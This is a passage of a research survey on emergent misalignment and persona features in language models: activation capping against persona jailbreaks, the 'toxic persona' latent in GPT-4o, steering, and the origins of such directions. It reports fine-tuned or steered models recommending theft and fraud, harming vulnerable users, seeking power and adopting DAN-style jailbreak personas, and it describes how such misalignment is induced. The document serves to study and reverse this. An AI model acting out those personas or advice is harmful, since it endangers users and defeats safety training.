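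With these settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. These reductions are relative. If a model started with harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, a 60% reduction would leave them in 26% to 35%, still far above the rate without a persona.

The team checked the models' abilities with four benchmarks:

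- IFEval, for following instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, for general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8k, for math (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, for emotional intelligence (171 problems)

Overall performance didn't fall, and some settings slightly improved some scores. The team chose the layers and the cap using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

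Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version responded to the distress by suggesting contact with other people. The team replayed the user's original messages in these tests, so the simulated user couldn't react to the capped model's replies. The team also used these conversations to confirm its choice of settings, so they aren't independent tests.

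Yoo and colleagues found that the threshold set for English is too high for other languages. Capping at that threshold would shift default answers most in the languages with the least text on the web.

### The cost to legitimate role-play

Capping pulls the angel and the demon toward the assistant equally strongly because both have the same projection. It could also weaken the character of a novelist's narrator or of Napoleon role-played for a history class. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, which is a reason to expect this effect.

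None of the four benchmarks measures role-play or fiction, so they don't show whether capping makes a model worse at either. EQ-Bench, the closest, tests emotional intelligence. The information broker example shows that a capped model can keep a role, but it is one conversation, and nobody scored how well the model played the part.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety-trained models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and capping could make this worse. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning a safety-oriented role into the model's weights, which avoids editing activations during use but could also make other characters harder to play. A direct test of capping would run the same role-play benchmark with and without it, using villains as well as harmless but distant characters, such as the angel.

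## The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that persona jailbreaks and fine-tuning on insecure code involve the same direction inside GPT-4o, a sparse autoencoder latent they named "toxic persona". A persona jailbreak changes a model's character for one conversation, while the fine-tuning can change it in all of them. The researchers found the connection with jailbreaks while looking for the cause of emergent misalignment. They published the study at ICLR in 2026.

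### Making misaligned models

The team first needed misaligned models whose training had nothing to do with code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. It also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In one question, a user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer is to use a saline spray and see a doctor. The obviously wrong answer is to spend more time in the sauna so that the body adapts. The subtly wrong answer is to take a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood, which sounds medical but would make bleeding worse.

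Each fine-tuning run used one kind of answer from one area. The team also trained models on secure and insecure code, and updated all of GPT-4o's weights instead of using LoRA.

To get a *misalignment score*, the team asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o rate how evil the answers were, from 1 to 5. The score is the percentage rated 4 or 5. The judge flagged refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic or absurd, and the team replaced these with new samples. The standard was stricter than the one Betley and colleagues used, since a wish for more power counted only if it involved harm.

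Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. Models trained on wrong advice about health, cars, math or science scored between 56% and 71% for misalignment, compared with about 20% for insecure code and 0% for the original GPT-4o. The car and math models scored about as high as the health model, even though ten of the 44 questions are about health and the health model could raise its score by repeating what it had learned. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, and the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

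Safety training made little difference. The team repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. After training on bad health advice, this version scored 61.1% and the ordinary one 61.7%. The gap was larger after training on insecure code, with the helpful-only model at 32.2% and the ordinary one at 19.1%, but the helpful-only model had already scored 7.3% before this training.

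Model size had a larger effect. Among versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of pre-training, misalignment generally increased with size once the models were large enough to answer coherently. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that only their two largest open models became reliably misaligned after training on insecure code.

### Misalignment from a single number

In all these runs, the model imitated answers that another model had written under instructions to be wrong. The fine-tuned model might have copied subtle signs of malice from those answers. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem, because the model writes its own answers and gets only a score for each one.

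Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader rewarded the model for insecure code or for inaccurate advice about health, law or cars. Training in several of these areas produced misalignment, which was stronger in a helpful-only version of o3-mini. The team concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

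The models' chains of thought give some direct evidence about the character involved. Before this training, o3-mini often stated in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", AntiGPT or DAN (short for "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak character). In one case, a helpful-only model rewarded for insecure code was asked for ways to make quick money. It first considered legal ideas, then reasoned that it could portray ChatGPT as DAN, and its final answer recommended theft and hacking bank accounts. Such references appeared in fewer than one in ten chains of thought, but they were more frequent in models rewarded for bad advice than in those rewarded for good advice.

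### Comparing the model before and after

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used the sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents described earlier. They had trained it on the base model, using pre-training text, because they expected the important concepts to form during pre-training. The comparison, which they call *model diffing*, had four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 evaluation questions and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed:

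$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the amount of latent $i$, averaged over all tokens except those in the system prompt.

2. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by their increase. Latent #10 is the one with the tenth-largest increase. They kept the top 1,000.

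3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 that raised misalignment most and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and the ten with the strongest effects became the final set.

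4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts on which each was most active, with help from another model.

The third step separates latents that can cause misalignment from those that merely increase along with it.

### The ten latents

The final column shows the original GPT-4o's misalignment score when the team steered it with each latent:

| Latent | The team's label | Typical text | Score |
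|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | 23% |
| #340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | 9% |
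| #401 | Fiction/narration | Mixed genres | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement | Playing down serious events | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews | 6% |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

The first four account for most of the effect. Each of the last five raises the score by less than ten points, even at a strength chosen separately for it, so high steering strength alone doesn't explain the 57%.

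Latent #10 is most active on quotations from people the surrounding text has shown to be morally questionable. OpenAI gives three examples of such speakers, who otherwise have little in common: a German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowd, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plotting to force Harry into marriage, and a man advertising a system for seducing any woman.

In conversations with chatbots, the latent is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users have flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 real jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests, and had o3-mini pick out the prompts that describe a rule-breaking character for the model to play. The latent's peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak had a higher peak than a randomly chosen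 ordinary request 96% of the time. It also distinguished them from other jailbreaks, such as requests framed as historical research, with an AUROC of 0.93, so the latent responds to more than an attempt to get around the rules.

When the team steered GPT-4o with latent #10, it answered like a comically evil villain. They call the latent a persona feature because they think it represents a whole character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. The jailbreak results support this interpretation, though the latent could also represent something narrower, such as the way bad people talk.

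The sarcasm latents make sense given the training data, where someone who recommends more sauna time for nosebleeds might be malicious or joking. In chat data, latents #89, #31 and #55 are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic. The sarcasm latents, including #340, have cosine similarities of 0.14 to 0.34 with one another, so they are related but distinct.

### Causing and suppressing misalignment

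Subtracting latent #10 reduced misalignment more in some fine-tuned models than in others. According to OpenAI, it almost completely suppressed the effect of insecure code but not the effect of bad legal advice. Training on bad legal advice also changed the model in ways that subtracting one direction at one layer couldn't undo.

OpenAI also warns that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them off, and calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning. The team used the same 44 questions to rank the latents, choose the steering strengths and measure the results, so the 57% may be somewhat higher than it would be on new questions.

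The latent's activation also rose more in every misaligned model the team compared than in any model trained on correct answers. This comparison was partly a new test, because the models trained on subtly wrong advice had not been used in the ranking. One evaluation question was enough to classify a model accurately, though unrelated questions worked less well. In mixed datasets, the latent's activation began to rise when only 5% of the answers were bad, before the misalignment score rose.

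Some models trained on harmless human-written data also gave answers that the judge rated as misaligned. One, trained on ordinary Python code, advised a user with a trespassing neighbor to urinate on the lawn to assert dominance. But these answers appeared together with incoherence, and latent #10 wasn't very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different problem from emergent misalignment. If they are right, the latent can distinguish a model with a malicious character from one whose answers are merely erratic.

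### Why training would strengthen a persona

Wang and colleagues' explanation is close to the persona selection model. They propose that fine-tuning makes wrong answers more probable by strengthening a malicious character GPT-4o had already learned, and that this also makes the character's other behavior more probable.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes as a helpful character 99% of the time and as a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful character gives dangerous health advice in 1% of its answers, and the malicious one in 50%. The overall rate is

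$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.50 \approx 0.015$$

If training raises the malicious character's share to 50%, the rate becomes

$$0.50 \times 0.01 + 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.255$$

Dangerous advice is now 17 times as common, although neither character's knowledge of health has changed. The malicious character also gives half the answers on every other subject, including money and politics.

The team tested part of this idea using the training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces. For a training answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

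$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it (including the user's question). The more probable the model finds the answer, the lower the loss. The team left GPT-4o's weights unchanged, steered it with latent #10 and measured the loss again. It fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

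So activating the toxic persona makes wrong advice more probable, as the proposal requires. But the test doesn't show that fine-tuning lowers the loss this way. A model could instead learn to give bad health advice and change nothing else, which might lower the loss more, and the test doesn't compare the two. Besides activating the persona, the same training weakens latents associated with the helpful assistant, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes.

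### Different kinds of misbehavior

A single score hides differences between misaligned models, so Wang and colleagues also used a broader set of 179 prompts covering particular kinds of misbehavior. They call a model's results its *misalignment profile*. The table compares GPT-4o under steering with three latents against two fine-tuned models (all figures are percentages):

| Behavior | Toxic persona (#10) | Sarcasm/satire (#31) | Sarcasm in fiction (#55) | Subtly bad health advice | Insecure code |
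|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 68 | 78 | 70 | 71 | 33 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 43 | 78 | 84 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 34 | 59 | 69 | 92 | 22 |
| Factual incorrectness | 0 | 22 | 18 | 83 | 12 |
| Invented facts | 16 | 81 | 71 | 100 | 68 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Code vulnerabilities | 36 | 67 | 61 | 53 | 32 |

The toxic persona will recommend crimes but gets its facts right. The sarcastic personas show more of nearly every behavior in this table, including absurd answers. Latent #10 had the highest overall score but wasn't the strongest on any row. Some of the weaker latents had narrow effects. The "scathing review" latent raised the overall score to only 6%, but it made GPT-4o rank résumés incorrectly 77% of the time.

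No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent. The clearest difference was in factual incorrectness, where the advice models scored between 61% and 92%, while none of the ten latents produced more than 22%. This is unsurprising, because the advice models were trained on wrong answers, and a model can learn to give wrong answers without taking on a persona. The persona latents are more useful for explaining behavior that was absent from the training data, such as a car-advice model's recommendation to rob a bank.

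The model trained on insecure code had the most unusual profile. It showed almost every measured behavior less often than the advice models did, and even wrote vulnerable code less often, at 32% compared with 53% to 84%. Its malicious answers were more often about control or violating privacy, while the advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from how they generated the data, not from anything special about code.

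The latents partly predict these differences. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, and models trained on it gave more satirical answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" latent, #249. These comparisons used only one training run per dataset, and the team says it has a limited understanding of how latents relate to particular behaviors.

### Reversing the change

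Misalignment turned out to be easy to reverse. The team took the model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct answers, four at a time. The misalignment score fell quickly, whether the answers came from the same area or a different one:

| Training steps | Examples | Secure code | Correct health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
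| 10 | 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Just 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the measured misalignment, and the remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice also worked. This is good evidence for the persona explanation, because health advice contains no information about writing safe code but could restore the helpful character.

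The repair was less complete than the main score suggests. On the broader prompts, some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent stayed above the original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different area suppresses the broad misbehavior without fully undoing what the model learned from insecure code. Another reason for caution is that Dubiński and colleagues found GPT-4.1 could score near zero on standard questions and still misbehave on prompts that resembled its training data.

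### Why this was an easy case

Finding the cause of a known problem is easier than finding a problem nobody has noticed. Wang and colleagues list several advantages they had:

- Betley and colleagues had already discovered the misbehavior and written questions that bring it out.
- A judge could recognize it easily, and it appeared without thousands of samples.
- The fine-tuning was short, so the original sparse autoencoder still worked on the changed model. Longer training might require other tools.
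- The training data was narrow and the misbehavior obvious, so the relevant latents were likely to be among the largest changes.

The team tested how much the first advantage mattered by repeating the ranking without the evaluation questions, using only fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 would probably have noticed them. But two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering step still depended on questions that reveal the misbehavior. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could therefore have listed candidate latents but not tested them this way.

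### Replications in open models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't check these results directly. In May 2025, a team in the Anthropic Fellows Program started similar work on two small open models, but stopped after learning of OpenAI's study. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes what the team found in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice.

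For this method, the team trained much smaller autoencoders, with 131,072 latents, on the chat models instead of the base models. The training data was about 70% pre-training text and 30% chat, with a small amount of misaligned text. They compared activations only at the last token before the answer, where information about the upcoming answer may be easiest to find. They computed the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' mean activations, then kept the 200 latents whose directions were most similar to it.

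To find which of these latents affected behavior, they steered the models with each one and asked 32 questions with two possible answers, including one about what to do with a lost wallet containing $500. The most influential latents were in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and 11 to 15 of Qwen.

The latents in Llama and Qwen resembled those in GPT-4o. Llama had one that was most active on prompts for an evil version of DAN, and another for AntiGPT and opposites in general. Qwen had latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Llama also had a latent for nonsense. When the team steered with it and asked for a way to make money quickly, the response was to fold a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time.

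For each model, the team picked ten relevant latents by hand and removed their contribution at one layer. Misaligned answers became much less common and the answers remained coherent. Some misalignment remained, which is understandable because none of the ten latents had a cosine similarity above 0.141 with the overall change. Each therefore accounts for at most about 2% (0.141²) of the change's squared length.

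In Llama, the same latents also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though the increase was usually smaller. This surprised the researchers, who suggested with very low confidence that chat training suppresses these latents so strongly that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. A small increase in a villain latent is therefore not proof that the training data was bad.

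The team repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 latents ranked in the top 200 for all three seeds, including all ten that the team had picked. In Qwen, 158 did, but these included only five of the team's ten. Two random lists of 200 would share less than one latent on average, so the overall changes were consistent across seeds, although the choice of individual latents was less consistent in Qwen.

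In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported a similar comparison across four open models. Misalignment training again strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The same kinds of latents appeared in models from different developers, which suggests that they come from something the models have in common. Vetter and colleagues then searched pre-training text for their source.

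## Where persona features come from

Web text is the obvious candidate for a common source of the villain features in different models. This explanation makes three claims: the model has the direction before it is trained to be an assistant, certain kinds of text activate the direction, and the model learned the direction from those texts. The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, since the direction can also activate on a villain in a story that wasn't in the training data. The evidence is good that the direction exists early, fair that certain texts activate it, and very thin that the model learned it from them.

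### Trait directions early in pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when trait directions first appear in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pre-training checkpoints.

The standard method relies on a system prompt, which a base model won't reliably follow, so the team gave the model text to continue. The text opened with a short description of a man named Alex, who wants to cause harm in one version and has strong ethics in the other. The next sentence began "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and the model wrote the rest. An LLM judge filtered the continuations, and the team took the difference of means as usual.

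The first usable vectors appeared 0.22% of the way through pre-training, after more than 10 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 novels' worth of text. Adding them to the same checkpoint's activations made its continuations show more of the trait. Earlier checkpoints wrote incoherent text or failed to portray the trait, so there was nothing to average into a vector. The directions had therefore formed by the 0.22% point, and may have formed sooner.

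The four traits emerged at different points in pre-training. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but the humor vector barely worked at the end of pre-training. The team thinks the order reflects how common and simple each trait is in the training text, but they didn't count examples of each. In a second open model, Apertus-8B, humor was easier to steer.

### Whether early vectors steer the finished model

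The directions changed considerably after they first appeared, mostly early on. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. The text used to compute the vectors also changed. Cruelty for its own sake became more common in the evil continuations, and evasive answers to problematic views became less common in the sycophantic ones. Of these two changes, only the increase in cruelty also appeared in Apertus.

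The team then added the early vectors to the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They generally still brought out their traits, and vectors from later checkpoints tended to work better. Although the vectors came from text about a fictional man named Alex, they changed how the assistant answered as itself. Lu and colleagues had found that the Assistant Axis from chat models also steered base models.

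Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as the same direction persisting through every stage of training, which is a little too strong for a cosine of 0.3. Adding one unit of an early vector moves the activation only 0.3 units along the final direction, and most of the change is in other directions. The shared component may make the model more evil, or the early vector may do so in a different way, as the team's separate vectors from descriptions, dialogue and stories seem to. Either way, a direction that can make the finished OLMo model more evil exists near the start of pre-training.

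Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model responded to the vectors. Imitating example answers weakened only the impolite vector, probably because the examples were polite. The evil vector seemed stronger after this stage, but both it and the sycophantic vector weakened at the next, when the model learned to favor preferred answers. Practice on checkable tasks had little further effect. The team suggests that vectors are easier to extract from chat models, but this can't explain the results of the transfer test, because every vector in that test came from a base model.

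The result for Apertus was weaker for evil, arguably the most important of the four traits for safety. The team could already extract working vectors at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, although the impolite and sycophantic ones mostly still worked.

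### What fine-tuning reuses

Even if a model has an evil direction from pre-training, fine-tuning on bad data could create a new one instead of using it. Vetter and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers in the same area. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned responses to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time.

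The team compared the two copies, whereas Wang and colleagues had compared misaligned versions of GPT-4o with the original. Comparing the copies filters out latents that change only because, for example, the training data is about medicine. From the latents that had changed most, the team picked 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant and used them to steer well-behaved copies. Steering with about 20% of these latents produced misaligned answers.

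The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, is most active on attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning, though some answers included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical. The best latents reached 35% in Gemma 2, 25% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. In these three models, steering with random latents from the same pool produced an average of 0.2% misaligned answers or less.

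So before the harmful training, the models already had directions that could cause misalignment. Because these were chat models, the experiment doesn't show whether the directions came from pre-training or post-training. It also doesn't show that a latent caused the misalignment of a particular fine-tuned model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that had induced the most misalignment did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models.

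The method also can't reveal a direction that fine-tuning created, because the autoencoder's list of latents is fixed and the comparison only shows which of them became stronger or weaker. *Feature Drift* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than adding new ones. It found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the activations of base and chat models about equally well, although individual latents were active to different degrees. But its case study was refusal, and one new direction for malice might hardly affect overall reconstruction quality.

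Neurons allow a comparison without a separate dictionary. In one part of each layer, neuron $j$ adds its own fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation $a_j$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_j a_j w_j$$

A neuron is like a small steering vector that is active only in some contexts. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally keeps the same set of neurons, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after.

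Researchers moved away from neurons partly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds is easier to interpret than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

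In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, the same researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model to find the neurons behind each trained behavior. They studied models with emergent misalignment, models with hidden triggers (backdoors) and models that had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap conclude that, in general, fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training. If so, these functions existed before fine-tuning, but comparing weights can't identify the texts that produced them.

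### Web documents that activate the features

Vetter and colleagues did look for such texts. The developers of the four models haven't disclosed their pre-training data, so the team used a stand-in, one million web documents from the public corpus assembled for OLMo, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each document $y$ and latent $i$, they averaged the latent's activation over all the tokens:

$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t f_i(y_t)$$

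Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the document and $f_i(y_t)$ is the latent's activation at token $t$. They computed this average for 23 latents that had caused misalignment and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages for each.

Many of these documents were about dark, manipulative characters, often in role-play fiction or on fan sites. Gemma 3's jailbreak latent was the most clearly associated with villains. Other documents dealt with domination and coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse and vigilante reports that presented harm as self-defense. Sarcasm latents were most active on mockery and irony about almost any subject. Much of the text came from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics. Adult content rarely activated the latents, but when it did, it activated them strongly, sometimes because of pushy advertising language. A filter for openly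 harmful pages would therefore miss a lot of the text that activates these latents.

This is evidence about what activates the latents, which may differ from what created them. It is also unknown whether any of the four models trained on these documents.

### Training on the documents

Fine-tuning on the documents is closer to a causal test. When the team trained each model on the unedited top 1,000 documents for one of its latents, that latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases. So training on the documents can strengthen a latent that already exists.

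To test whether a latent's top documents can also cause emergent misalignment, the team chose three latents, one each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. For each latent, they filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000 using scores for quality and misalignment. A language model wrote a user request to fit each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the document while keeping its content and tone. The cleaned document served as the assistant's answer.

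These human-written answers didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. In the runs where fewer than 10% of responses were incoherent, the misalignment rate never exceeded 0.83%. Unedited documents caused misalignment even less reliably, and the models' responses often resembled web pages.

The team then had GPT-4o-mini use the same documents as a starting point for new questions and answers. As a control, they repeated the process with random documents. With the same number of examples and the same learning rate, the misalignment rates were:

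| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents that activate the latent | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic answers based on those documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The human-written documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's responses and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, compared with 16% and 10% for the synthetic answers based on them. The synthetic answers also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% after training, at a lower learning rate, on answers based on documents for Gemma 3's latent. Apart from the incoherence rates, all these rates are well below the 17% to 35% from harmful advice.

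Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the chosen documents accounts for most of the effect. In the table, this holds for Gemma 3, where 6.46 of the 10.42 points come from using the chosen documents instead of random ones. For Gemma 2, only 2.5 of the 6.25 points do, so more than half the effect appears even with random documents. Across models and learning rates, the chosen documents roughly doubled the odds of a misaligned answer. Every run used the same random seed, so the exact differences could change with another seed.

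The persona selection model offers one explanation for the failure of human-written text. A fan page about a villain, even when presented as the assistant's answer, gives little evidence about the assistant's character, because an honest assistant could also describe a villain. Cruel advice to a user is much stronger evidence. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers identify that persona efficiently. But the synthetic answers differ from the documents in both format and authorship. Testing human-written replies with the same malicious content would show which difference matters.

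### How to test what created them

The failed fine-tuning runs don't rule out villain stories as the original source of these features, because training a finished chat model on 1,000 documents is very different from pre-training a base model on trillions of tokens. A direct test, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford, would add or remove such documents during pre-training and check whether the features still form.

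Researchers could test whether villain documents help create the evil vector without repeating all of pre-training. In OLMo, a usable evil vector appears within the first 0.22% of pre-training, so they could repeat just that stretch without those documents and try to extract the vector again. OLMo's corpus is public, so they would know what they had removed. If the vector no longer appeared, that would be good evidence that the documents helped create it. If it still formed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model could also learn about cruelty from war histories, court reports or online arguments.

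## Removing and injecting a persona subspace

If fine-tuning on bad advice causes broad misalignment by strengthening a direction the model already has, then blocking that direction during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment, and adding it to a model without such training should produce it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one chat model on different kinds of bad data and found nearly the same direction for misalignment in each copy, which suggested that a single direction might be enough for both experiments.

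*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the copies' difference-of-means directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. One copy gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing the direction from its activations at every layer cut this to 0.25%, and removing it at one layer cut it to 4%. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

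### Small models and rank-1 adapters

The same researchers published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025). A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately misalign to study it. Their datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports can misalign even small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 3 billion parameters on these datasets, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time. This model is far smaller than those that became consistently misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests.

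Turner and colleagues also showed how small the change to the weights can be. In a rank-1 adapter, the matrix $B$ has one column $b$ and $A$ has one row $a$, so an input $x$ produces

$$W'x = Wx + \gamma\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

Like a neuron, the adapter always adds the same vector $b$, and only the amount depends on the input.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice and again got broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turns sharply at one point in training. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first trained on bad advice, but not when they switched to good advice and then back to bad, so the turn isn't a reliable sign of misalignment.

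One direction doesn't reproduce everything a larger adapter does. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compared published versions of Qwen2.5-14B on a test of how strongly a model prefers harmless tasks. The rank-1 sports and finance versions kept about half of the original preference, while the rank-32 versions kept far less. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found the opposite trend for insecure code, where misalignment fell as the rank increased.

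### How widely models share the direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared direction extends to other kinds of training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The model trained on medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48%, which fell to 1.30% when its own direction was removed and rose to 15.28% when the insecure-code direction was removed instead.

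The format of the data seems to matter a lot. In a Qwen model, the medical direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a direction from training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the new direction's cosine similarity with the original was only 0.46. The evidence supports the idea that models trained on chat-style answers share a direction, but not that a single direction is behind all emergent misalignment.

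Each layer splits its attention among several *heads*. Haseeb and Tahir also ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations toward misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five for all three of their small fine-tuned models.

They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output those heads had before fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The test used only nine questions. All three models also started from the same weights, so models from different developers might not show this overlap.

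### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a model trained on reckless financial advice becomes misaligned in general more easily than it learns to be reckless only about money. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that study found the general solution easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights, and a stable one keeps working if the weights change slightly.

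Giving reckless advice on every topic requires one change to the model, which should be especially easy to make if the model already has a direction for recklessness. The model must also recognize the topic and switch between two characters if it is to be reckless about money but careful about everything else.

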